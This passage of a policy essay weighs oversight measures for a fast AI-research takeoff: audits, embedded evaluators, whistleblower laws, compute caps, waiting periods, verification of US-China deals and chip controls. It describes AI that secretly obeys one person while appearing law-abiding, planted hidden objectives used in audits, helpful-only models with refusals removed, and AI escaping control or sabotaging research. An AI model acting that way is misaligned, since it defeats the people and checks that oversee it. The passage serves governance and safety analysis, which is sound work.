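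The more serious weakness is that the company writes the framework. If the framework sets no limit on automated research, the company could automate all its research and still pass the audit. Audits are also only yearly, so a company that finished automating its research on a random day would wait six months, on average, for the next one. The Illinois House passed the bill by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). With that much support, an amendment giving the state the full report may be one of the easier improvements to win.

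A stronger audit would cover the whole company, including its internal models, its security and how it makes safety decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, and the paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors have more access to confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the two highest levels aren't yet feasible. Anyone planning for a takeoff in 2027 should therefore assume that a determined company could hide a model from its auditors.

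Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit findings to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a summary. They also want findings to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, so that a company can't keep citing an audit of a model it has replaced.

Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the company they audit chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited, and they want a separate body to supervise the auditors. In June, Anthropic proposed that each company hire evaluators with no financial ties to it. The Decoder reports that this plan includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from picking the most lenient.

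Audits are more useful if takeoff is slow, because auditing firms would have time to train staff, develop the methods that the higher audit levels require and learn from failures. On a short timeline, there may be only one or two rounds of audits before they matter most.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company all year, so they can learn of a new model before staff start to rely on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has begun working with such evaluators, who get access similar to an employee's. He wants a federal law to include embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development. Chan, Winter and colleagues compare embedded evaluators to Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors and federal bank supervisors.

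METR's work at Anthropic showed how useful this kind of access can be, but its public report contained redactions. The main weakness of such access is that an evaluator who can see everything but disclose very little may reassure the public without good reason. A company can also end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become inconvenient, and evaluators who work with the same people for years may become reluctant to criticise them.

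A contract could prevent some of this by giving evaluators a right to warn a named government official within a day, requiring 90 days' notice before the company ends the arrangement, and making that notice public. A company and an evaluator could sign it within weeks, so it is one of the few forms of oversight that could be ready for a takeoff in 2027. But it would bind only companies willing to sign and would not give evaluators the power to stop anything.

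Amodei hopes that competition for staff and customers will lead other companies to copy good practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this can happen but calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Both want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave companies liable for the harm they cause. Their disagreement about voluntary action matters less for embedded evaluators than for other measures, because a voluntary arrangement can start now and a later law can extend it to every developer.

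If takeoff is slow, evaluators are still useful but don't need to be on site every day. Regular audits could replace much of their work at lower cost, and the evaluators who stay should rotate between companies.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about dangers that auditors don't think to ask about. California's law protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

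SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who runs training but has no such duties may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. That law covers reports of violations, but it may not help an engineer who sees something dangerous that is still legal. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to newspapers.

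Large developers in California must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who files one, and inform directors of the reports every quarter. They need not inform a director whom a report accuses. Illinois has similar rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that employees there may also use the attorney general's hotline.

Whistleblowing works partly because misconduct usually needs the help of many people. Suppose each person who knows about a dangerous secret project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 500 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99 percent. If automation cuts the number to 20, the chance falls to about 18 percent. Whistleblower protections therefore become less effective as a company replaces its researchers with AI.

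A legislature could partly compensate by protecting all staff and contractors, and by requiring a minimum number of people to review the work of AI systems that do research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* mentions that policymakers may have to decide on minimum levels of human involvement. Protecting more people costs little and is worth doing at any takeoff speed, though it works better in a slow takeoff because more people stay involved for longer. A permanent minimum number of human reviewers is harder to justify, since it could become a pointless expense once better oversight methods exist.

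### An industry-funded regulator

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American brokerages. Companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the White House was reportedly considering a similar plan.

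The proposal would do little about a rapid takeoff, because a company that kept its best model in-house would never have to submit it. To be useful, the body would have to test models before the company's own staff use them for research. It would also need a legal right of access, since companies currently decide what evaluators may see for each release, under confidentiality agreements.

Industry funding could undermine public trust in an oversight body, as it did for credit-rating agencies during the 2008 financial crisis, because they took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. The Council on Foreign Relations essay recommends paying for safety standards with money from outside the industry and using the companies' contributions for shared testing tools. Even an honest body would attract spies, because one breach could reveal information about every leading company's unreleased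 models.

A new federal system could reduce oversight in the short run. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that Congress might cancel state AI laws before the federal replacement can function. If the replacement took two years, the gap could last for an entire early takeoff. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until a federal body is carrying out the equivalent one.

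The standards body makes much more sense if takeoff is slow, because it could then improve its tests with each generation of released models.

### Who commands the company

Oversight lets outsiders see what a company is doing, but someone still has to decide whether it may continue. A chief executive ordinarily needs employees to carry out a reckless decision, and investors or competitors can often correct it within a year or two. A rapid takeoff weakens all these checks. The executives who direct the automated researchers would command the equivalent of millions of skilled staff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that a handful of people could then make the decisions about dangerous capabilities.

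The board of directors is the most obvious remaining check, but most boards work slowly. A company moving at ten times its old pace would make thirty months' worth of progress between quarterly board meetings, and ten months' worth if directors took a month to replace the chief executive.

A company can prepare for a rapid takeoff by reserving a few decisions for its board, such as whether AI may help design its successor and whether to move a large share of chips from customers to research. Directors would need their own technical staff and direct contact with the auditors, so they don't depend on the chief executive for information. They would also need a way to halt a training run within hours. None of this requires new legislation, although a legislature could make it compulsory.

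A company's legal form provides less protection than it may appear to. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose against profit but does not in itself give anyone outside the company a veto over a training run. How much protection a company's structure provides depends on who can remove the directors, who can change the rules, and what the directors can see without the executives' permission. It also depends on the speed of takeoff. A foundation or trust that can replace the board at its next annual meeting has real power in a ten-year takeoff, but very little in a six-month one.

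Board control has its own dangers. Directors are also a small group whom the public did not elect, and they may own shares that would rise in value if the company went faster. The rules can weaken over time, especially if investors can vote to change them. If takeoff is slow, these commitments remain useful only if someone outside the company, such as a state attorney general, can enforce them.

### AI-enabled coups

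Anyone trying to seize a country by force needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the government running and technicians to maintain communications. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI that does their work without refusing would remove this protection. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned of this danger in their 2025 report *AI-enabled coups: How a small group could use AI to seize power*. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite the report for the claim that automating important state functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a usurper needs.

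They also describe how people with secret or privileged access to a leading model could threaten institutions more directly, for example by persuading selected decision-makers.

How someone might use AI to seize power depends on when takeoff happens. Armies and ministries adopt new technology slowly, so a usurper in 2027 would still need the help of most of the people they would have needed in 2025. The more plausible threat in an early takeoff comes from a few people inside a company, or officials working with them, who have a far better model than anyone else and use it for hacking or manipulation. By 2040, governments may have handed much more of their work to AI, and a usurper who controlled those systems could do without many of the people who might have refused to help. Safeguards for an early takeoff should therefore start with access to the leading company's internal models, while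 those for a later one should concentrate on how governments use AI.

Chan, Winter and colleagues also note that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power. If several companies have similar capabilities, each can help detect and resist an attack by another. An early lead is therefore especially dangerous. By Taylor's figures, cited earlier, an American decisive advantage followed by extreme concentration of power is about seven times as likely if AI research is automated in 2027 as in 2045.

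Existing state laws barely address this threat. California and New York define catastrophic risk as mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. An executive who used an obedient AI to blackmail legislators while closely supervising it would probably fall outside this definition. Both laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, and California's does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

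#### AI that follows the law

One proposed safeguard is to require AI systems to obey the law even when they are ordered to break it. For example, if an official told a law-following AI to delete records that a court had ordered the government to keep, the AI would refuse, as a conscientious clerk might. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest this requirement for AI that governments use. It would make sense to apply it to the leading developers too, because their executives could have access to powerful AI before the government does.

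The rule is hard to apply when the law is in dispute. A president might declare an emergency and claim powers that a court will not review for weeks. An AI that always obeyed the president would be useless as a safeguard, but one that settled constitutional questions by itself would have power that nobody gave it. A reasonable compromise would be for the AI to refuse any irreversible action until a court has ruled, and otherwise to follow the ordinary reading of the law. This could still do harm in a real emergency that required immediate action, and it would not protect against a government that had already captured the legislature and the courts.

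Someone could also train an AI to appear law-abiding while secretly obeying one person. Researchers are working on ways to detect such hidden aims, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* describes experiments in which one team plants a hidden objective in a model and another tries to find it. Outside auditors could run the same exercise on a company's models, though finding planted objectives would not prove that they could find every real one.

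Helpful-only models may be the most dangerous gap, because the staff who use them have removed the refusals this safeguard depends on. Safety researchers have good reasons to use these models, so a complete ban would hinder their work. A better rule would require approval from two people on different teams for each use, and logs that executives can't alter and an outside evaluator can read.

A requirement to follow the law is at least as useful in a slow takeoff as in a fast one, and may be more useful. Even then, governments would probably give AI more work each year, and courts would have time to decide difficult cases before the systems became very powerful. If takeoff comes early, controls on helpful-only models are more urgent, because a company could adopt the controls within weeks.

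### The danger of government access

Measures that protect the public from a company can give too much power to the government. Officials who can inspect every leading model and read the companies' secrets would know more about AI than any court or legislature. They could use that knowledge, and the power to halt training runs, to favour one company or to obtain its best model for themselves. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows how quickly relations between a government and a developer can become hostile. The Council on Foreign Relations essay warns that a testing body that mishandles secrets could become an extension of the intelligence agencies, without the protections that normally apply to those agencies.

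The risk that government officials would misuse their access to the leading company's models is a good reason to design that access carefully, but it doesn't justify leaving the company unmonitored. If embedded evaluators cut the risk of executives misusing the company's best model by three percentage points, and the access officials gained added two points of risk from the government, the total risk would still fall by one point. If better design halved the added risk, the total would fall by two points.

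The simplest improvement is to separate the power to inspect from the power to command. A nuclear inspector can read a plant's instruments without being allowed to run the reactor. Similarly, an AI evaluator needs to see how a company uses its model but doesn't need a copy of the weights. Evaluators could report to the executive branch, a legislative committee and a court, so that no president alone could suppress their findings. Chan, Winter and colleagues also want governments to buy AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches, and to give citizens and civil society access to AI that can help them detect and challenge abuses.

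Any new power of access should have an expiry date. Otherwise, in a slow takeoff, the government could use it for many years while the danger that justified it remained distant. The separate reporting lines and the tools for courts and legislatures should be permanent, because they will be useful however quickly AI develops.

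## Slowing automated AI research when rivals may not

Auditors, courts and legislatures can't start working ten times faster just because a company does. If a takeoff would move too fast for them, the alternative is to slow the company down. Supporters call this pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capability without necessarily stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for it in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). The three did not settle how much to slow down or who should go first.

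### What a delay is worth

Delaying takeoff by a year improves a bill's chance of being ready in time as much as finishing the bill a year sooner. In the earlier lead-time example, the extra year added 34 percentage points to that chance under the 2027 forecast, but only about three under the 2031 forecast. Unlike speeding up one bill, a delay also helps every other measure in preparation.

The value of the extra time also depends on what people can do with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little about dangerous systems by studying them. Today's models are far more informative, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If so, an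 organisation that expects takeoff in 2035 should save its political support for a later slowdown, when researchers will have better models to study, though one that expects takeoff in 2027 won't have that later opportunity.

The idea has support inside the industry. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. According to a headline listed in the AI Daily Brief newsletter, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories asked for tools rather than an immediate slowdown, so they may disagree about every proposal below. Voters may be more willing to support a slowdown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too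 fast and 8 percent too slowly.

### Four options for American companies

A week after the letter, the AI Futures Project published four ways for the US government to act on its own. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. A company could comply by using all its computing power to serve customers. Lifland and colleagues see the pause as a stopgap until officials can let training resume under a better rule, and think the government could impose the pause with almost no preparation. The order that shut down two Anthropic models in June suggests they are right about the speed, but it also shows that the legal basis might be shaky.

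A more lasting rule would divide each company's computing power. At least 70 percent might go to customers, at least 25 percent to safety research, and at most 5 percent to everything else. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so they would instead check that the company publishes the code and results of whatever it counts as safety work. A company would then have little reason to pass off capabilities research as safety work, because its competitors could read about any valuable discovery. The drawback is that foreign developers could read about it too.

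Officials could instead restrict which models may do AI research, for instance to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would lengthen the takeoff and postpone the point at which an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

The most ambitious option is to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would judge whether a company was running, say, less than a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe a month. A company would then gain from choosing a safer but less efficient design, and could move faster whenever it had a strong case that doing so was safe. A limit of 1 percent a month is not very cautious, since it comes to 11 percent a year and 30 percent over three years. Nobody can yet measure such a risk to the nearest percentage point. Lifland and colleagues accept that this option needs the most preparation and is more vulnerable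 to an incompetent or malicious government, so it suits a long timeline much better than a short one.

The think tank IFP prefers to specify in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and to shift resources away from them only if a company crosses a threshold. This avoids delaying new medicines if the danger never arises, but it depends on the trigger working in time.

### The 15 percent cap

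By November the AI Futures Project had a more detailed plan. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to publish how they use their computing power and independent auditors to verify the figures. They call these reports verified compute allocation disclosures. The plan would then cap the share used to make models more capable. In their example of a company with no cap, that share is about two thirds, while serving customers takes about a fifth.

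The company would log every job run on its chips, recording who ran it, on what hardware and for how long. It would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, then sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. Jobs that serve both safety and capability research would count against the cap. A report might come out every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as harmless.

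Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The start date and the level of the cap are only two of the assumptions such an estimate needs. A simple formula gives an idea of the others. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one from Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

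Cutting research from 66 to 15 percent of total computing leaves it with 23 percent of its original amount. If the researchers are people and their number stays the same, the pace of research falls to about half (0.23^0.45 = 0.51). If AI does all the research on the same capped chips, labour also falls to 23 percent, and so does the pace. A superhuman AI researcher that is eight months away at full speed would arrive eight months late at half the pace and about 27 months late at 23 percent. A delay of a year is a reasonable estimate between the two, provided every leading company complies and takeoff was already close.

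If the same milestone were eight years away, a permanent cap that halved the pace would add another eight years. Society would lose a great deal by waiting that long for the benefits, and lawmakers would have had plenty of time to catch up without the cap. A cap therefore needs an expiry date or a condition for lifting it. It would also weaken over time as companies bought more chips. If a company's total computing power doubled, a 15 percent cap would allow as much computing as 30 percent of the old total.

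Tadepalli's own result strengthens the case for a cap. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration, but he puts AI's share below half after allowing for the growth in research computing. If he is right, restricting that computing would slow the company more than METR's figure implies.

The companies would have strong reasons to cheat. A fuller version of the plan, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), concedes that the basic method isn't robust enough. A company might rent computers that don't appear in its logs, or label capability work as something else. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of the company's total computing power, a company reporting 15 percent might really be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than the law allowed.

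Even so, the disclosures are worth having without a cap. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. A company could start publishing disclosures voluntarily within months, and an organisation that dislikes caps could still support disclosures as part of ordinary oversight.

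Nobody has settled whether computing power for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. In the economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), taking it from customers early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. This seems to count against the AI Futures Project's plan, which gives customers more computing power and capability research less. But the regulator in Gan's model must meet a deadline for every new capability, so the model doesn't show what a long slowdown would achieve. It is better evidence that extra safety research is worthwhile even without a slowdown.

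### Waiting periods

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a federal law that would bar companies from using a significantly more capable new frontier model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days after its completion. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. It has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said the extra time had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

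Research continues during the wait because the company can keep using its previous AI model. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both estimate the resulting delay. They both use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that their estimates are right.

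| Milestone | Delay from a 60-day or longer wait | Delay from a 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland) | about 2 months, for 60–90 days | 2 weeks |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 3.5–5 months, for 60–90 days | 4 weeks |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days, for 60 days | 37 days |

Lifland estimates the effect of the six-week pretraining delay at only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates it. The company's other research continues during the delay.

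A wait has a larger effect as progress speeds up, because it sets a minimum time for each trip around the feedback loop. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that software doubles every 4.6 months when full automation begins and that the pace depends on the amount of AI labour. A 60-day wait keeps the AI researchers 0.43 doublings behind, which makes progress about 26 percent slower. A 14-day wait makes it about 7 percent slower. At ten times today's pace, software would double every two weeks, and a company whose AI researchers were always 60 days old could not sustain that pace.

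A cap, by contrast, has most of its effect at the start. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer caps but would ideally combine them with lags. They think the choice is close enough that advocates should push for whichever is more feasible.

The effect of a waiting period depends heavily on its wording. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait covers every incremental improvement from January 2027. If it covers only a model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company that improves its model slightly each week might never have to wait. The length of the wait also determines what outsiders can do during it. METR took eleven weeks to assess Anthropic, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one.

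A California bill, SB 27, would impose both a cap and a wait on companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 8 December 2026, and both rules would take effect on 1 April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill might gain a year or so if all goes well. They have advised one of its co-sponsors but still list serious weaknesses. The bill doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. It exempts models trained with less than 10^25 operations, though a new model below that line may already be better than a larger one from several months earlier. Independent verification would begin only in October 2028, eighteen months after the limits take effect.

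SB 27 would also move exceptionally fast, taking less than four months from introduction to legal effect, compared with twelve for SB 53. But Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher is now May 2027, so by his estimate the bill has only about an even chance of being in force at least a month before the event it is meant to delay.

### Too little, or too much

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour who offers to slow to 85. Six waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days, even if AI needs six more generations to escape control and all progress stops during each wait. The models in the table allow research to continue during the waits and give even shorter delays. Häggström also objects that Amodei won't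 adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too.

Lifland's deeper disagreement with Amodei is about how long it would take to make the risks of AI very small. Amodei thinks the right choices can achieve this, and rejects a halt because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. A year gained by slowing down at home may be enough if Amodei is right about how quickly safety research can succeed, but if Lifland is right, that year is useful mainly for negotiating a longer slowdown.

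Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. Anthropic has adopted a wait less than a quarter as long as the one Amodei recommends for everyone, which gives this criticism some support. But commercial pressure is also a reason for a law, because a rule that binds every large developer hurts each of them much less than it would hurt one company acting alone.

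Others think a slowdown would do harm. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that a developer needs a lead to take burdensome safety measures. If the leading companies paused, those behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. This is a good argument against a long voluntary pause by the leader, but not against a cap that also applies to the followers.

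Leavy (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the plan would hold back American open-weight models when China already leads in them. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model, three billion times in six months. The objection applies mainly to tests and controls on release, because a cap on internal research would not stop a company from publishing the models it already has.

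The critic Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, called a slowdown "literally impossible" and said that Musk would never agree to one. Three months later Musk publicly backed the idea by endorsing an essay, but this committed him to far less than giving up chips would.

#### Stopping alone

Some critics want a leading company to stop whatever the others do, a position known as SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, opposed making this the main demand in his essay *Against SURA*. He still supports a global pause, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. But he wants to keep open a fallback in which the more careful companies get as far ahead as they can and then spend the lead on safety. Vitalik Buterin,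 a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this fallback amounts to racing for national dominance, because each side believes it is the good one and must therefore go faster.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a compromise in which a company would unilaterally stop capability research, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody followed. If nobody followed a two-month pause, a company that had been four months ahead would lose half its lead, while one that had been two weeks ahead would lose first place. A conditional pause is therefore least risky for a clear leader, whose automated research is also the most dangerous. Irving warns that the condition would be difficult to apply, because executives would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following.

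### Would China catch up?

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Forethought's Parrack (2026) argues that the important American advantage is in chips. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, but its lead in research is only a few months. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The company could therefore devote part of its advantage to safety and still keep up.

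On these figures, the pace of research rises with roughly the square root of computing power. If both companies now put 66 percent of their computing power into research, the American company, which has 3.5 times as much in total, could cut its share to 19 percent and still match the Chinese one. Under the 15 percent cap, it would have about 80 percent as much research computing as its rival and work about 11 percent more slowly, so its lead would shrink by a little over a month each year. A cap of about 20 percent would avoid this modest loss.

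The surplus chips could run AI workers instead. If China put half its computing power into research and one American company matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left over for other uses as China. If four companies each matched it, the ratio would be 14. Parrack also thinks a steadier pace might not be much slower, since OpenAI has already lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

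The argument fails if China can pool its chips and the United States can't. Suppose the leading American company owns two ninths of American computing power, and all of China's chips together provide half as much as that company has. Pooling would then reduce the ratio from 3.5 to 2 and the advantage in research speed from 1.9 to about 1.4, so keeping the lead would require a much looser cap. Parrack also considers what happens if export controls fail. These controls keep the ratio high, so a long slowdown depends on enforcing them throughout.

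The third danger is that the United States loses its lead without noticing. Before a takeoff, it could easily regain the lead because it has more chips. A US company two months behind but moving at 1.9 times its rival's pace would catch up in a little over two months. During a rapid takeoff, it might never catch up, because the fifteenfold software advantage from the earlier example of a three-month lead would outweigh 3.5 times as many chips. The compute advantage is therefore a good reason to slow down early, but it does not show that the United States can let China start a takeoff first.

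#### When the rival is copying

Slowing American companies would also slow anyone who learns from them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil or steal, and worse algorithms to steal. If 40 percent of a rival's progress comes from copying and the American leader drops to half its pace, the rival falls to 80 percent of its former pace. A three-month lead then lasts ten months, instead of the six it would last if the rival didn't slow down.

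Better security weakens this effect. If Anthropic's new defences against distillation are as good as it reports, Chinese companies will depend less on American progress and a slowdown will affect them less. The defences are still worth having because they protect the lead directly, but an advocate shouldn't count the full benefit of both preventing copying and slowing the companies that copy. Parrack wants part of the time gained from a slowdown to be spent protecting American companies against espionage, which could quickly erase their lead.

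#### Why a lead matters

Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading systems can shape the rules for everyone else. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard argues that those who warn of this danger have to show how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, given that factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to make these irrelevant, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

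An organisation can put this trade-off into numbers. Suppose a slowdown would cut the chance of losing control of AI by five percentage points but raise the chance of a decisive Chinese advantage by ten. The slowdown is worthwhile only if such an advantage is less than half as bad as losing control. People who agree on every forecast could still disagree about how bad the two outcomes are, so a legislator should know whether a disagreement is about the forecasts or about that comparison.

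### Agreements between states

A treaty would remove the main objection to slowing down, if both sides kept to it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes states coordinating to control the pace of frontier AI development before any serious domestic regulation. Lifland and colleagues now think it may be better to start with domestic action. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

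The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence likely to be fatal if built with current methods, drafted a stricter agreement in 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances while leaving today's safe applications in use. The coalition would limit the computing power used in a training run and restrict research that could get around the limit. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what they were used for. Nothing weaker would be enough if MIRI is right about the danger, but the world would give up decades of benefits if takeoff is slow and the danger manageable.

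#### Verification

Neither government would rely on the other's word. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can check compliance. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that computing power is the most promising thing to check, because officials can measure it and only a few companies have much of it. It also warns that export controls already make chips contentious.

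A strict limit makes hidden chips more valuable. Suppose a country declares 100 units of computing power and may use 15 for research. A secret site with another 15 would double its research computing and, on the square-root rule, speed up its research by about 40 percent. Before the limit, when the country used 66 units for research, the same site would have sped it up by only about 11 percent. A treaty with a strict limit therefore needs better inspection than one with a loose limit. Inspectors also need time to locate chips that companies have already sold, so a government that wants a treaty in 2030 should start counting them now.

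#### The talks of 2026

The United States and China have at least started to talk about AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account included a call for AI to stay under human control. Voice of America reported that the US Treasury secretary described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but that no written statement released after the talks included it.

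None of this limits training or automated research. The incident channel is the most useful result if timelines are short, because officials could use it in the first hours after an AI escaped and attacked computers in both countries. It would be more useful if each side named the people who would answer and rehearsed a call. Josefely's proposed route to a verified slowdown starts after such a warning shot, when both governments might accept terms they would reject today. Negotiators could use that opportunity only if someone had already drafted the terms.

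### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of restraint that needs no treaty. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected this response.

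Several states can already carry out cyberattacks, so the threat could be available long before a treaty. But it works only if rivals can see what a company is doing with its internal models, and in a rapid takeoff they would have only months to act. They might also mistake a temporary growth spurt for a takeoff. If the two were equally common, and intelligence agencies raised the alarm in 90 percent of takeoffs and 20 percent of spurts, about 18 percent of alarms would be false. Attacking a data centre in response to a false alarm could start a war.

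Short timelines make sabotage both more tempting and more dangerous. Verified disclosures could reduce the danger, because a rival would have less reason to attack if it could see that research was staying below a cap. An organisation could work on those disclosures, and on a way for governments to quickly ask about each other's intentions, without endorsing the threat of sabotage.

### Chip controls

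Chinese companies have kept close to the frontier despite having far fewer chips. Anthropic's explanation includes smuggled chips, copying from American models and the use of American chips in foreign data centres, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses the last of these by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

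Restricting chip rentals can have an effect within weeks, because users lose access as soon as the data centre stops the service. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips. China can't quickly replace the chips. An analysis cited by Anthropic puts the total computing capacity of Huawei, China's main chip designer, at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

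The controls suit a short timeline for the same reason. Over ten years, they give China a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, and Ord's imagined 2035 shows where that could lead. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. So far, the small gap between Chinese and American models supports that view. But chips matter more as AI does more of the research, so controls that barely affected the race in 2025 could have a large effect on a takeoff in 2027.

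According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three bills that would tighten the chip controls. The bills would help preserve the advantage that lets the United States slow its own research without falling behind, but they may also make China less willing to let foreign inspectors count its chips. An American negotiator could offer to relax some controls in return for verified limits on research, but only while China still needs the chips.

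### What a short timeline changes

The table gives a rough judgement of how soon each measure could start to work.

| Measure | Earliest date | If takeoff is near |
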